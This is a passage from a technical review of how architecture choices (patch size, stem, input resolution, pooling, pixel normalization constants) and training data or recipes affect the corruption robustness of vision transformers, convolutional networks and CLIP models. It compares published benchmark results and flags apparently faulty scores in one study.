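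Rank difference also favours models with low clean accuracy for a purely statistical reason. If clean and noisy ranks are imperfectly correlated, a model near the bottom of one list will tend to be closer to the middle of the other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two ranks. For a model with clean rank $r$ among 1,174, the best linear prediction of the rank difference is

$$-(1-\rho)(r - 587.5)$$

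If the correlation were 0.6, a value made up for illustration, this would predict +132 places for the 16-pixel model and −53 for the 32-pixel one. The difference between these predictions is 185 places, so 185 of the 262 places could be explained even if patch size had no effect on robustness.

Retained accuracy is also inconclusive, because it assumes that losses are proportional to clean accuracy. On Taori and colleagues' line, a drop in clean accuracy normally brings a more than proportional drop in corrupted accuracy. The 32-pixel models lose less than that line predicts in seven of the nine pairs, and one of the other two pairs is a near tie. But the line describes a mixture of corruptions and mainly convolutional networks. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a much lower slope, 0.80, for Gaussian noise among blended CLIP models, and with that slope the 16-pixel models do better in five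 pairs. These checkpoints therefore show that smaller patches give fewer errors on noisy images, but not which patch size is better at equal clean accuracy.

The results are similar on a wider set of corruptions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested six pairs of vision transformers with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and the benchmark's four extra ones.

| Model size | Pretraining data | Clean accuracy, 16 / 32 (%) | Corrupted accuracy, 16 / 32 (%) | Retained accuracy, 16 / 32 (%) |
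|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet-1k | 77.9 / 73.4 | 52.2 / 48.8 | 67.0 / 66.5 |
| Large | ImageNet-1k | 76.5 / 71.2 | 49.3 / 47.7 | 64.5 / 67.1 |
| Base | ImageNet-21k | 84.0 / 81.3 | 65.8 / 62.8 | 78.4 / 77.3 |
| Large | ImageNet-21k | 85.1 / 81.0 | 70.0 / 65.1 | 82.3 / 80.3 |
| Base | JFT-300M | 84.1 / 80.7 | 67.7 / 62.8 | 80.5 / 77.7 |
| Large | JFT-300M | 87.1 / 84.4 | 76.1 / 70.9 | 87.3 / 84.1 |

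The models with 16-pixel patches have higher corrupted accuracy in every pair and retain more of their clean accuracy in five. But all six models with 32-pixel patches again lose less accuracy than Taori and colleagues' line predicts, so larger patches may have a small advantage at equal clean accuracy.

Changing a transformer's patch size affects the body as well as the stem. At an input resolution of 224 pixels, the body processes 196 positions with 16-pixel patches but only 49 with 32-pixel patches, so it does much less computation with the larger patches. A fair test of the stem would keep the amount of computation the same.

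### Patch stems in convolutional networks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, ran such a test. They started from four variants of ResNet, each with a different arrangement of convolutions in its blocks. An ordinary ResNet stem has overlapping 7 by 7 filters followed by max pooling. They replaced this stem with non-overlapping patches, as in a vision transformer, and varied the patch size. Larger patches reduce computation in the early stages, so they added blocks to the third stage. Every network ended with the same 7 by 7 grid. They trained all the networks on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs with the recipe developed for the transformer DeiT.

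Another of the stems tested has four 3 by 3 convolutions in sequence, each halving the resolution. The table gives averages over the four variants.

| Stem | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | Range of error over the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet stem | 79.8 | 48.7 | 47.7 to 50.1 |
| 4-pixel patches | 79.9 | 49.4 | 48.6 to 51.2 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.8 | 46.4 | 45.4 to 47.6 |
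| 16-pixel patches | 78.1 | 43.6 | 42.5 to 44.3 |
| Four 3 by 3 convolutions | 79.5 | 48.0 | 46.2 to 49.0 |

Going from 4-pixel to 8-pixel patches lowers the error on corrupted images by 3 points (2.4 to 3.6 across the four variants) and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Going to 16-pixel patches lowers the error by nearly 3 more points, even though clean accuracy drops by 1.7 points. The training data, recipe and computation are the same throughout, so this is much stronger evidence for an effect of stem size than any comparison of public checkpoints. The networks still differ in depth, because those with larger patches have more blocks.

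The stem of small convolutions reduces the resolution as much as 16-pixel patches do, but its error is 4.4 points higher, so early downsampling alone does not explain the benefit. The theory suggests that one wide filter may average out noise in a way that a series of narrow ones does not. But averaging out noise cannot be the whole explanation, because 16-pixel patches were also 3.5 to 6.0 points more accurate than 4-pixel patches on photographs with the texture of artworks, and those images have no added noise. Larger patches probably also change which features the network learns.

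Wang, Bai and colleagues borrowed three changes from transformers: a 16-pixel stem, larger filters inside the blocks, and fewer activation and normalization layers. With all three, the four variants had corruption errors of 40.9% to 42.3%, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Their clean accuracy was within a point of DeiT-S's. The stem alone provided more than half of the improvement in each variant, so part of the advantage that earlier studies attributed to self-attention could come from the transformer's stem.

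A large patch stem also has drawbacks. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021), enlarging a patch layer inside a transformer's stem steadily worsened clean error and made training less stable. The best stem may also depend on the threat. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that a convolutional stem with more gradual downsampling withstood adversarial attacks better than a stem with 4-pixel patches.

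### Input resolution

Kim and colleagues' scores also cover nine pairs of base-sized transformers that differ in input size. In each cell, the 224-pixel model comes first and the 384-pixel model second.

| Patch side (pixels) | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ImageNet-1k | 79.2 / 81.1 | 62.2 / 60.2 | 78.6 / 74.3 |
| 16 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 84.5 / 86.0 | 71.2 / 70.9 | 84.2 / 82.4 |
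| 16 | CLIP (OpenAI), then 1k | 85.3 / 86.2 | 67.1 / 68.6 | 78.6 / 79.5 |
| 16 | CLIP (OpenAI), then 12k and 1k | 85.9 / 87.0 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 82.4 / 79.4 |
| 16 | CLIP (LAION), then 1k | 85.5 / 86.6 | 67.9 / 66.6 | 79.4 / 76.9 |
| 16 | CLIP (LAION), then 12k and 1k | 86.2 / 87.2 | 71.2 / 70.4 | 82.7 / 80.7 |
| 32 | ImageNet-1k | 74.9 / 78.8 | 58.4 / 59.7 | 78.0 / 75.7 |
| 32 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 80.7 / 83.4 | 65.3 / 63.7 | 80.9 / 76.4 |
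| 32 | CLIP (LAION), then 12k and 1k | 83.3 / 85.4 | 65.6 / 65.6 | 78.7 / 76.8 |

Both measures favor the 224-pixel model, which retains more accuracy in eight of the nine pairs and has the better rank difference in all nine. In the first pair, for example, it is 1.95 points less accurate on clean images but 1.98 points more accurate on noisy ones, so it does better on noise than expected from its clean accuracy, for any positive slope between clean and noisy accuracy. The same holds in five other pairs. The exception on retained accuracy is the OpenAI CLIP model fine-tuned only on ImageNet-1k, which does better with noise at 384 pixels.

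The effect is fairly consistent, but its cause is uncertain. The theorem on downsampling implies that shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels with smoothing would divide the noise variance by about 2.9, but only if the noise is already in the image when the software shrinks it. If the software adds noise after resizing, each pixel has the same amount of noise at both sizes. A 16-pixel patch would then cover a smaller piece of the object at 384 pixels, usually with less contrast, so the signal in each patch would be weaker relative to the noise, although the network would have more patches to combine.

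Kim and colleagues also trained ResNets from scratch at resolutions from 224 to 896 pixels, and again found lower resolutions more robust to noise. This is evidence that resolution itself affects robustness, regardless of how developers produced the public checkpoints. The result may still depend on the test procedure, because enlarging the stored ImageNet-C images for a 384-pixel model alters the noise. It also does not carry over to adversarial attacks. The adversarially trained networks in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) were most robust to these attacks when tested at 256 or 288 pixels, above their training resolution.

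### Average and max pooling

Pooling replaces a small window of values with a single value. A ResNet stem uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window. Average pooling takes the mean, so if the window has $m$ values, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise variance falls to $\sigma^2/m$.

Max pooling tends to select values that noise has pushed up. Let $S_i$ be the true values, $\eta_i$ the noise and $i^*$ the position of the largest true value. The maximum of the noisy values is at least $S_{i^*} + \eta_{i^*}$, whose expected value is $S_{i^*}$, so

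$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i (S_i + \eta_i)\right] \geq \max_i S_i$$

The upward bias of max pooling is largest when all values in the window are equal. For nine equal values, Kim and colleagues calculate a bias of 1.49$\sigma$ and a mean squared error of 2.56$\sigma^2$, compared with no bias and an error of 0.11$\sigma^2$ for average pooling. If one value is far above the rest, max pooling returns that value with its noise, so the mean squared error is $\sigma^2$.

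To test this, they trained a ResNet-50-D, a ResNet-50 with a modified stem and downsampling, on five small image datasets. They changed only the pooling in the stem and repeated each run with five random seeds. A third version used nearest-neighbour pooling, which keeps one value from a fixed position. At test time, they added noise with a standard deviation from 10% to 22% of the pixel range.

| Image set | Clean accuracy, max (%) | Clean accuracy, average (%) | Noisy accuracy, max (%) | Noisy accuracy, nearest (%) | Noisy accuracy, average (%) |
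|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 | 45.2 | 53.6 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 80.5 | 81.6 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Aircraft | 68.8 | 69.6 | 31.5 | 26.9 | 44.8 |
| Birds | 67.3 | 65.9 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 31.1 |
| Cars | 84.8 | 83.2 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |

Under noise, average pooling is better than max pooling on all five sets, by 5.3 points on average. Mean clean accuracy falls by 0.3, so it cannot explain the gain. The gain ranges from 13.3 points on aircraft to 0.5 on cars, and the gain on cars is well within the variation between seeds. A deeper ResNet-101-D gained 4.2 points on average, with the same two sets at the extremes. Replacing the pooling in the later layers as well made little further difference, so the choice seems to matter most in the stem.

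The theory explains the advantage of averaging but not the order of the other two methods. In a uniform window, nearest-neighbour pooling has less than half the squared error of max pooling, yet the network using it did worse than the max-pooling network on four of the five sets. Squared error in one layer evidently does not reliably predict the accuracy of the whole network, perhaps because a fairly constant upward bias does little harm in later layers, or because max pooling preserves strong features useful for recognition.

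The networks differ only in pooling, so this is good evidence that pooling itself affects noise robustness. But the evidence comes from small, specialized image sets and a single corruption type. Averaging also blurs the features slightly, so the benefit may not extend to images that are already blurred.

### Pixel constants and CLIP models

The fourth pattern concerns training as well as architecture. Among the base-sized transformers with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel inputs, the four supervised models all move up the ranking under noise and the four CLIP models all move down. Average retained accuracy is almost the same (81.2% for the supervised models and 80.8% for the CLIP models), but the groups differ in clean accuracy. A closer comparison is therefore between the best supervised model, with 85.1% on clean images, and two CLIP models with 85.3% and 85.5%. With noise, the supervised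 model scores 74.5% and the CLIP models score 67.1% and 67.9%, a gap of about 7 points.

Kim and colleagues attribute the weakness of CLIP models mainly to preprocessing. The supervised transformers divide each colour channel by 0.5, while CLIP models divide by about 0.27, which makes every pixel difference larger. Suppose that the network after this step is $f$, and that a change of size $\epsilon$ in its input can change its output by at most $L\epsilon$. If $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three channel constants, then noise $\eta$ in the image can change the output by at most

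$$\frac{L}{s_{\min}} \lVert \eta \rVert$$

CLIP's smallest constant is 0.2613, so the bound is 0.5 / 0.2613 = 1.91 times as large as with constants of 0.5.

A looser bound does not mean that the network is more sensitive, because the bound limits the worst possible change, which may be far larger than any that random noise produces. The bound also treats $L$ as fixed, although $L$ depends on the weights. If the preprocessing divides by $s$ and the first layer multiplies by a weight $w$, the result depends only on $w/s$. A network with constants of 0.27 can therefore compute the same function as one with 0.5 by using smaller weights in its first layer and adjusting the bias. Dividing by a smaller number also increases the object's contrast and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

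The constants can still matter for a pretrained network, because its weights were trained on inputs of a certain scale. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several transformers with different constants, each time using the same constants in training and testing. The table compares the original OpenAI CLIP model with a supervised transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Image set | CLIP model, CLIP constants | CLIP model, 0.5 | Supervised model, CLIP constants | Supervised model, 0.5 |
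|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 70.2 | 77.3 | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 76.9 | 86.9 | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| Aircraft | 49.1 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Birds | 57.7 | 65.1 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| Cars | 72.4 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 83.3 |

(Accuracy on noisy images, in per cent.)

Switching to 0.5 raises the CLIP model's noisy accuracy by 9.8 points on average but the supervised model's by only 1.1. The factor of 1.91 is the same for both, so it alone does not determine the size of the effect. With each model's usual constants, the CLIP model is about 20 points behind the supervised model on average, and changing its constants removes about half of that gap. The change also raises its accuracy on clean images by 4.4 points on average and by 11.5 on aircraft, so the new constants seem to improve fine-tuning generally as well as reduce sensitivity to noise.

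Something else must explain the other half of the gap. CLIP models learn from different images and with a different objective, but a model that shares neither can be just as sensitive to noise. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. With constants of 0.5, it scored lower than the CLIP model on noisy images from all five sets. On pets, where the two are almost equally accurate on clean images (93.3% and 93.2%), it scored 75.2% with noise and the CLIP model 77.3%. Further training with labels also helps CLIP models. With the same constants, those fine-tuned on the 12k set before ImageNet-1k score more than 3 points higher on noisy ImageNet images than those fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k alone, but only 0.7 points higher on clean ones.

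Kim and colleagues tested whether CLIP's learned weights could be responsible. They replaced one block of the CLIP model at a time with the corresponding block of a supervised transformer, then fine-tuned the result on the pet photographs. With a third set of constants, common for ImageNet models, the unaltered network scored 58.4% with noise. Replacing the last block raised this to 60.8%, and replacing only one set of weights within that block raised it to 63.8%. Changing the constants helped more. Their table for this test lists 70.2% for constants of 0.5, but their main results list 77.3% for 0.5 and 70.2% for CLIP's own constants.

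The swaps are weak evidence that the weights are harmless. Each block in a trained network relies on the output of the blocks before it, so a block from another network may fail whether or not it is robust. Replacing the second block, for example, reduced accuracy on clean images to 40.7%. The supervised model's robustness could also depend on many blocks working together, and replacing them one at a time would not reveal this.

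They also tested the one architectural difference between the two kinds of transformer, an extra layer normalization (`norm_pre` in timm) that CLIP models apply before the first block. They trained transformers on ImageNet with and without this layer. The correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 76.1% of noisy images with the layer and 69.0% without it. On clean images, the figures were 94.1% and 93.8%. The extra layer therefore does not explain why CLIP models are sensitive to noise, and may even reduce that sensitivity.

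## Training data and training recipe as rival explanations

The largest average gap so far between convolutional networks and transformers with equal clean accuracy is 0.07 in retained accuracy. The two groups usually also differ in training data and recipe. To judge how much of the gap is due to architecture, a researcher needs to know how much corruption error changes when only the data or the recipe changes.

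### More data for the same architecture

Hesse and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised average retained accuracy by 0.04 for convolutional networks and 0.06 for transformers. The increase was significant at p < 0.1 for transformers, but was not significant for convolutional networks even at the study's loosest threshold of 0.2. The convolutional group is small and its retained accuracy varies from about 0.5 to more than 0.7, so most of its networks could have improved without the average increase reaching significance.

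Higher clean accuracy can account for both rises in retained accuracy. Clean accuracy rose by 2 points for the convolutional networks and 3 points for the transformers. On Taori and colleagues' line, gains of that size normally add 0.04 and 0.06 to retained accuracy, which matches the observed rises. Because of rounding, the observed and expected rises could still differ by about 0.02 in either direction.

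These pairs differ in more than their data. The ImageNet-21k counterparts of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are BiT networks, which use a different type of normalization. For several vision transformers, the collection lists the two checkpoints under different papers, so their recipes probably differ too. The individual scores suggest that these differences matter a great deal. In each cell, the ImageNet-1k version comes first.

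| Network | Both versions from one paper | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | Yes | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | Yes | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.73 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| TinyViT-5M | Yes | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| DeiT3-L | Yes | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.80 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
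| ViT-B/32 | No | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.58 / 0.75 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| ViT-L/32 | No | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.75 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| ViT-L/16 | No | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.84 | +0.12 | +0.30 |

When both versions of a network come from one paper, the larger dataset adds little or nothing beyond the gain in clean accuracy. The large gains are all in networks whose training recipe probably changed as well. A study that recorded only the dataset would attribute the whole gain of 0.30 for ViT-L/16 to the data. The recipe can also change between versions within a single paper.

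The checkpoints that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested cover a wider range of data, from about 1.3 million images in ImageNet-1k to 300 million in JFT-300M. Moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k raises the accuracy of the base-sized transformer with 16-pixel patches on corrupted images by 13.6 points, compared with the 13.7 predicted from its clean accuracy. The large transformer gains 20.7 points, compared with a predicted 19.2. Moving to JFT-300M adds another 1 to 2 points beyond the prediction for each model. More ordinary labelled images therefore improve accuracy on corrupted images mostly by making the network a better classifier.

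The amount of training data can still change which family is more accurate. When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' transformers were less accurate on ImageNet-C than ResNets of similar size. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved most of the transformers, and with JFT-300M they were more accurate than ResNets on most corruptions. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also eliminated the ResNet's lead in Feuer and colleagues' experiment.

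A regression needs an interaction term to represent this. Let $F$ be 1 for transformers and 0 for convolutional networks, and let $D$ be 1 for the larger of two datasets and 0 for the smaller. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}(C) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(A) + fF + dD + hFD$$

At equal clean accuracy $A$, the transformers' lead on the logit scale is $f$ for models trained on the smaller dataset and $f + h$ for models trained on the larger one. If the researcher leaves out $h$, the estimated lead depends on how many models in the collection were trained on each dataset.

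### The same web images with different architectures

With CLIP models, researchers can compare architectures trained on the same, much larger dataset. A CLIP model has a text encoder and an image encoder, which can be a convolutional network or a transformer. It classifies an image by choosing the category name whose encoding is closest to the image's, so it needs no training on ImageNet labels. Several groups have trained different image encoders on the same collection of captioned web images, and Hesse and colleagues tested some of these models.

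| Training images | Image encoder | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | ConvNeXt-B, 320-pixel input | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LAION-2B | ConvNeXt-L | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

With LAION-2B, the convolutional encoders lead by 0.02 and 0.03. They are also a percentage point more accurate on clean images, which would account for all but about 0.01 of the lead. With OpenAI's images, the transformer leads the ResNet-50 by 0.19, and clean accuracy explains only about 0.03 of that. The ResNet is a much older design than ConvNeXt, so this fits the earlier finding that the family gap depends on which convolutional networks a study includes. The ResNet-50's score may also be unreliable, because the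 same collection lists OpenAI's ResNet-101 as retaining only 0.04, which is hard to believe.

The next comparison holds the encoder fixed and changes the images.

| Training images | ViT-B/16: clean | ViT-B/16: retained | ViT-L/14: clean | ViT-L/14: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| DFN-2B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
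| DataComp-XL | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The datasets rank in the same order for both encoders, apart from a tie, so the differences are unlikely to be chance. Across datasets, retained accuracy varies by 0.06 for the smaller encoder and 0.09 for the larger one, more than the difference between ConvNeXt and the vision transformer on LAION-2B. Neither clean accuracy nor the number of images explains the order. The DFN-2B models are the most accurate on clean images but rank in the middle on retained accuracy, and the best results come from one of the smaller datasets. The groups that trained the models also chose their own training settings, so the images may not explain all of the effect.

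CLIP models also retain far more accuracy than ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 labels 63% of clean images correctly and retains 0.64 of that accuracy on corrupted images, while Taori and colleagues' line predicts about 0.40. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes this advantage. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, a version of the same image encoder labels 82% of clean images correctly and retains 0.70 of that accuracy, exactly what the line predicts. Its accuracy on corrupted images rises from 40% to 57%, but its clean accuracy rises by more. A study therefore has to record whether a CLIP model has been fine-tuned, since the two versions share their web images and architecture but have very different residuals.

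Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compared image encoders in six practical settings: medical images, driving, factory inspection, faces, satellite images and food photographs. They gave the language model GPT-4o a description of each setting and had it choose suitable corruptions from a fixed list. Larger CLIP encoders were more robust, and ViT-L/14 did best overall. Smaller patches and higher resolution helped only in some settings.

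Their main score has the same name as the ImageNet-C score, mCE, but is defined differently. It divides a model's error by that of a chosen baseline model, uses an accuracy that weights all classes equally, and averages over the corruptions selected for one setting. mCE values from the two benchmarks therefore cannot be compared.

Koddenbrock and colleagues found that the best ViT-L/14 was the version with QuickGELU, an activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each block). The training data may partly explain this. OpenAI used QuickGELU in its original CLIP models, while many later reproductions trained on other images use standard GELU, so comparing the two activations can amount to comparing two datasets.

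### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

The best evidence on recipes comes from Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They gathered 48 ResNet-50 checkpoints and excluded any model trained on outside images or with any change to the architecture, even a different activation function. They tested every checkpoint on the same computer at 224 pixels, without resizing or cropping the stored ImageNet-C files again.

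Accuracy on ImageNet-C ranges from 28.8% to 59.5%. The table shows 11 of the models. The residuals are again relative to Taori and colleagues' line and are approximate, partly because Gavrikov and Keuper average over 19 corruptions (the standard 15 plus the benchmark's four extras).

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C-bar accuracy (%) | Residual on ImageNet-C |
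|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 41.1 | 39.7 | −3.5 |
| timm recipe A1 | 80.1 | 50.9 | 49.0 | −1.8 |
| timm recipe A3 | 77.6 | 41.0 | 43.2 | −6.4 |
| timm recipe B2K | 79.3 | 52.3 | 50.1 | +1.3 |
| torchvision's newer recipe | 80.3 | 50.0 | 49.7 | −3.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | 46.2 | +3.4 |
| PixMix | 78.1 | 53.0 | 59.5 | +4.5 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 59.5 | 51.3 | +15.6 |
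| SimCLRv2 (pretrained without labels) | 74.9 | 44.3 | 40.7 | +2.0 |
| Stylized images only | 60.2 | 39.8 | 36.8 | +17.7 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.5 | 28.8 | 31.9 | +11.8 |

DeepAugment makes extra training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network with altered weights. Combined with AugMix, it raises ImageNet-C accuracy by 18.4 points over the original recipe and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The architecture and the source photographs are the same, so the recipe must be responsible for nearly all of the difference.

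Part of that gain comes from training on images that resemble the test images. On ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are deliberately unlike those in ImageNet-C, the gain over the original recipe shrinks to 11.6 points. PixMix, which blends photographs with fractals and other patterned pictures, trails DeepAugment with AugMix by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C but leads it by 8.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. Still, most of these recipes beat the original one on both sets.

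The very large effects come from training designed for robustness. General-purpose recipes, which aim mainly at high clean accuracy, differ much less. The collection has ten of them, nine from timm and one from torchvision, another model library. Nine of the ten have a clean accuracy between 79.2% and 80.3% and an ImageNet-C accuracy between 49.0% and 52.3%. The tenth, A3, is the shortest of three related recipes and does worse on ImageNet-C than its clean accuracy would suggest. Between two typical modern checkpoints of equal clean accuracy, the recipe therefore makes a difference of a few points in ImageNet-C accuracy.

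The two largest positive residuals outside DeepAugment belong to models with poor clean accuracy. A model trained only on stylized images has a residual of +17.7 but classifies fewer corrupted images correctly than one trained with the original recipe. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on both clean and corrupted images when the simulated attacks are strong. In Hesse and colleagues' averages for 11 architectures, adversarial training similarly lowered clean accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74 and retained accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62. The fall in retained accuracy is much smaller than the line predicts.

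Gavrikov and Keuper mainly wanted to find out why some training recipes generalize better. One popular explanation is shape bias, the tendency to recognize an object by its outline instead of its texture. They measured it with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The original ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21% of its correct decisions, the model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix in 52%, and the model with the strongest adversarial training in 72%. That adversarially trained model has the lowest ImageNet-C accuracy of all 48 models, so a stronger shape bias does not reliably lower corruption error.

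They also report that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once they held the architecture fixed. So just as a training recipe can create an apparent effect of architecture, comparing models with different architectures can make a by-product of training look like a cause of robustness.

### Checking the A1 scores

Hesse and colleagues report an even larger recipe effect, in the opposite direction. They compared 19 architectures trained in standard ways with the same architectures trained with the A1, A2 and A3 recipes, which combine stronger augmentation, a different loss and newer optimizers and run for 600, 300 and 100 epochs, respectively. Average retained accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.06 with A1 and was just as low with A2 and A3, although clean accuracy hardly changed. Hesse and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting.

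Both studies include ResNet-50 trained with all three recipes, so we can compare their scores after dividing Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet-C accuracies by clean accuracy to put both studies on the same scale.

| ResNet-50 recipe | Clean accuracy, Hesse | Retained accuracy, Hesse | Clean accuracy, Gavrikov and Keuper | Retained accuracy, Gavrikov and Keuper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
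| A1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| A3 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The checkpoints are probably identical, because the clean accuracies match and both studies credit the recipes to the same paper. The original recipe also gets similar scores in both studies. But with A1, one study's results imply that the network labels 4% of corrupted images correctly, while the other study measured 51%. The choice of corruptions can't explain this gap, because a network that scored 4% on the standard 15 types and 51% on all 19 would have to average more than 200% on the other four.

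The collapse for ResNet-50 is almost certainly a testing error. A1 improves retained accuracy by 0.10, and about 0.07 of that comes from its higher clean accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a similar check for the other 18 architectures, but their scores are just as low, so they probably have the same problem. All of these networks use batch normalization, and a fault in how the test code handled the stored averages could explain the low scores, but many other networks with batch normalization in the same collection have normal scores.

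Three networks in the standard group (SENet-154, ResNet-50-D and RegNetY-4GF) also have scores below 0.1, so the problem affects more than this one comparison. Without those three, the group would average about 0.58 instead of 0.50.

It may also have reversed the study's finding on semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled images. Hesse and colleagues report that semi-supervised training lowers average retained accuracy from 0.58 to 0.45 over 13 pairs of models. Five of the semi-supervised models are ResNets or ResNeXts that score between 0.05 and 0.08. The other eight are EfficientNets, which must average about 0.69 to give an overall average of 0.45. Their ordinary counterparts average 0.61, so semi-supervised training seems to help these eight.

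Anyone using the published scores in a regression should remove or retest these suspect checkpoints. Nearly all are convolutional networks trained with particular recipes, so their published scores would distort the coefficients for both family and recipe.

### Effect sizes side by side

The table below shows the main comparisons on one scale. The last column is the change in retained accuracy minus the change that Taori and colleagues' line predicts from clean accuracy.

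| What changes | Evidence | Clean accuracy (points) | Retained accuracy | Beyond clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: ImageNet-1k to 21k, convolutional | 14 pairs, Hesse | +2 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Data: ImageNet-1k to 21k, transformers | 16 pairs, Hesse | +3 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Data: LAION-2B to MetaCLIP-400M, ViT-L/14 | 1 pair, Hesse | +4 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Recipe: original to A1, ResNet-50 | 1 pair, Gavrikov and Keuper | +4 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
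| Recipe: original to DeepAugment with AugMix, ResNet-50 | 1 pair, Gavrikov and Keuper | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Family: convolutional to transformer | 46 matched places, Hesse | 0 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Family: ConvNeXt-L to ViT-L/14, both on LAION-2B | 1 pair, Hesse | −1 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

These figures are not equally reliable. Some are averages over many networks, while others come from a single pair, and the two studies average over different sets of corruptions. The CLIP rows are for models with no ImageNet training, and a line fitted to ordinary classifiers is a poor guide to such models. The family average includes the faulty RegNetY-4GF score. The two ImageNet-21k rows also reflect some changes in training recipe.

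Even so, the table shows that a recipe could easily produce the family gap. If training like DeepAugment with AugMix adds 0.25 to retained accuracy, the share of checkpoints trained this way need only be 28 percentage points higher among transformers than among convolutional networks to produce a gap of 0.07, even if architecture has no effect. General-purpose recipes would have to be distributed more unevenly, because those with similar clean accuracy differ by at most 0.05 in retained accuracy. They could explain most of the gap only if nearly all the transformers used the best of these recipes and nearly all the convolutional networks used the worst.
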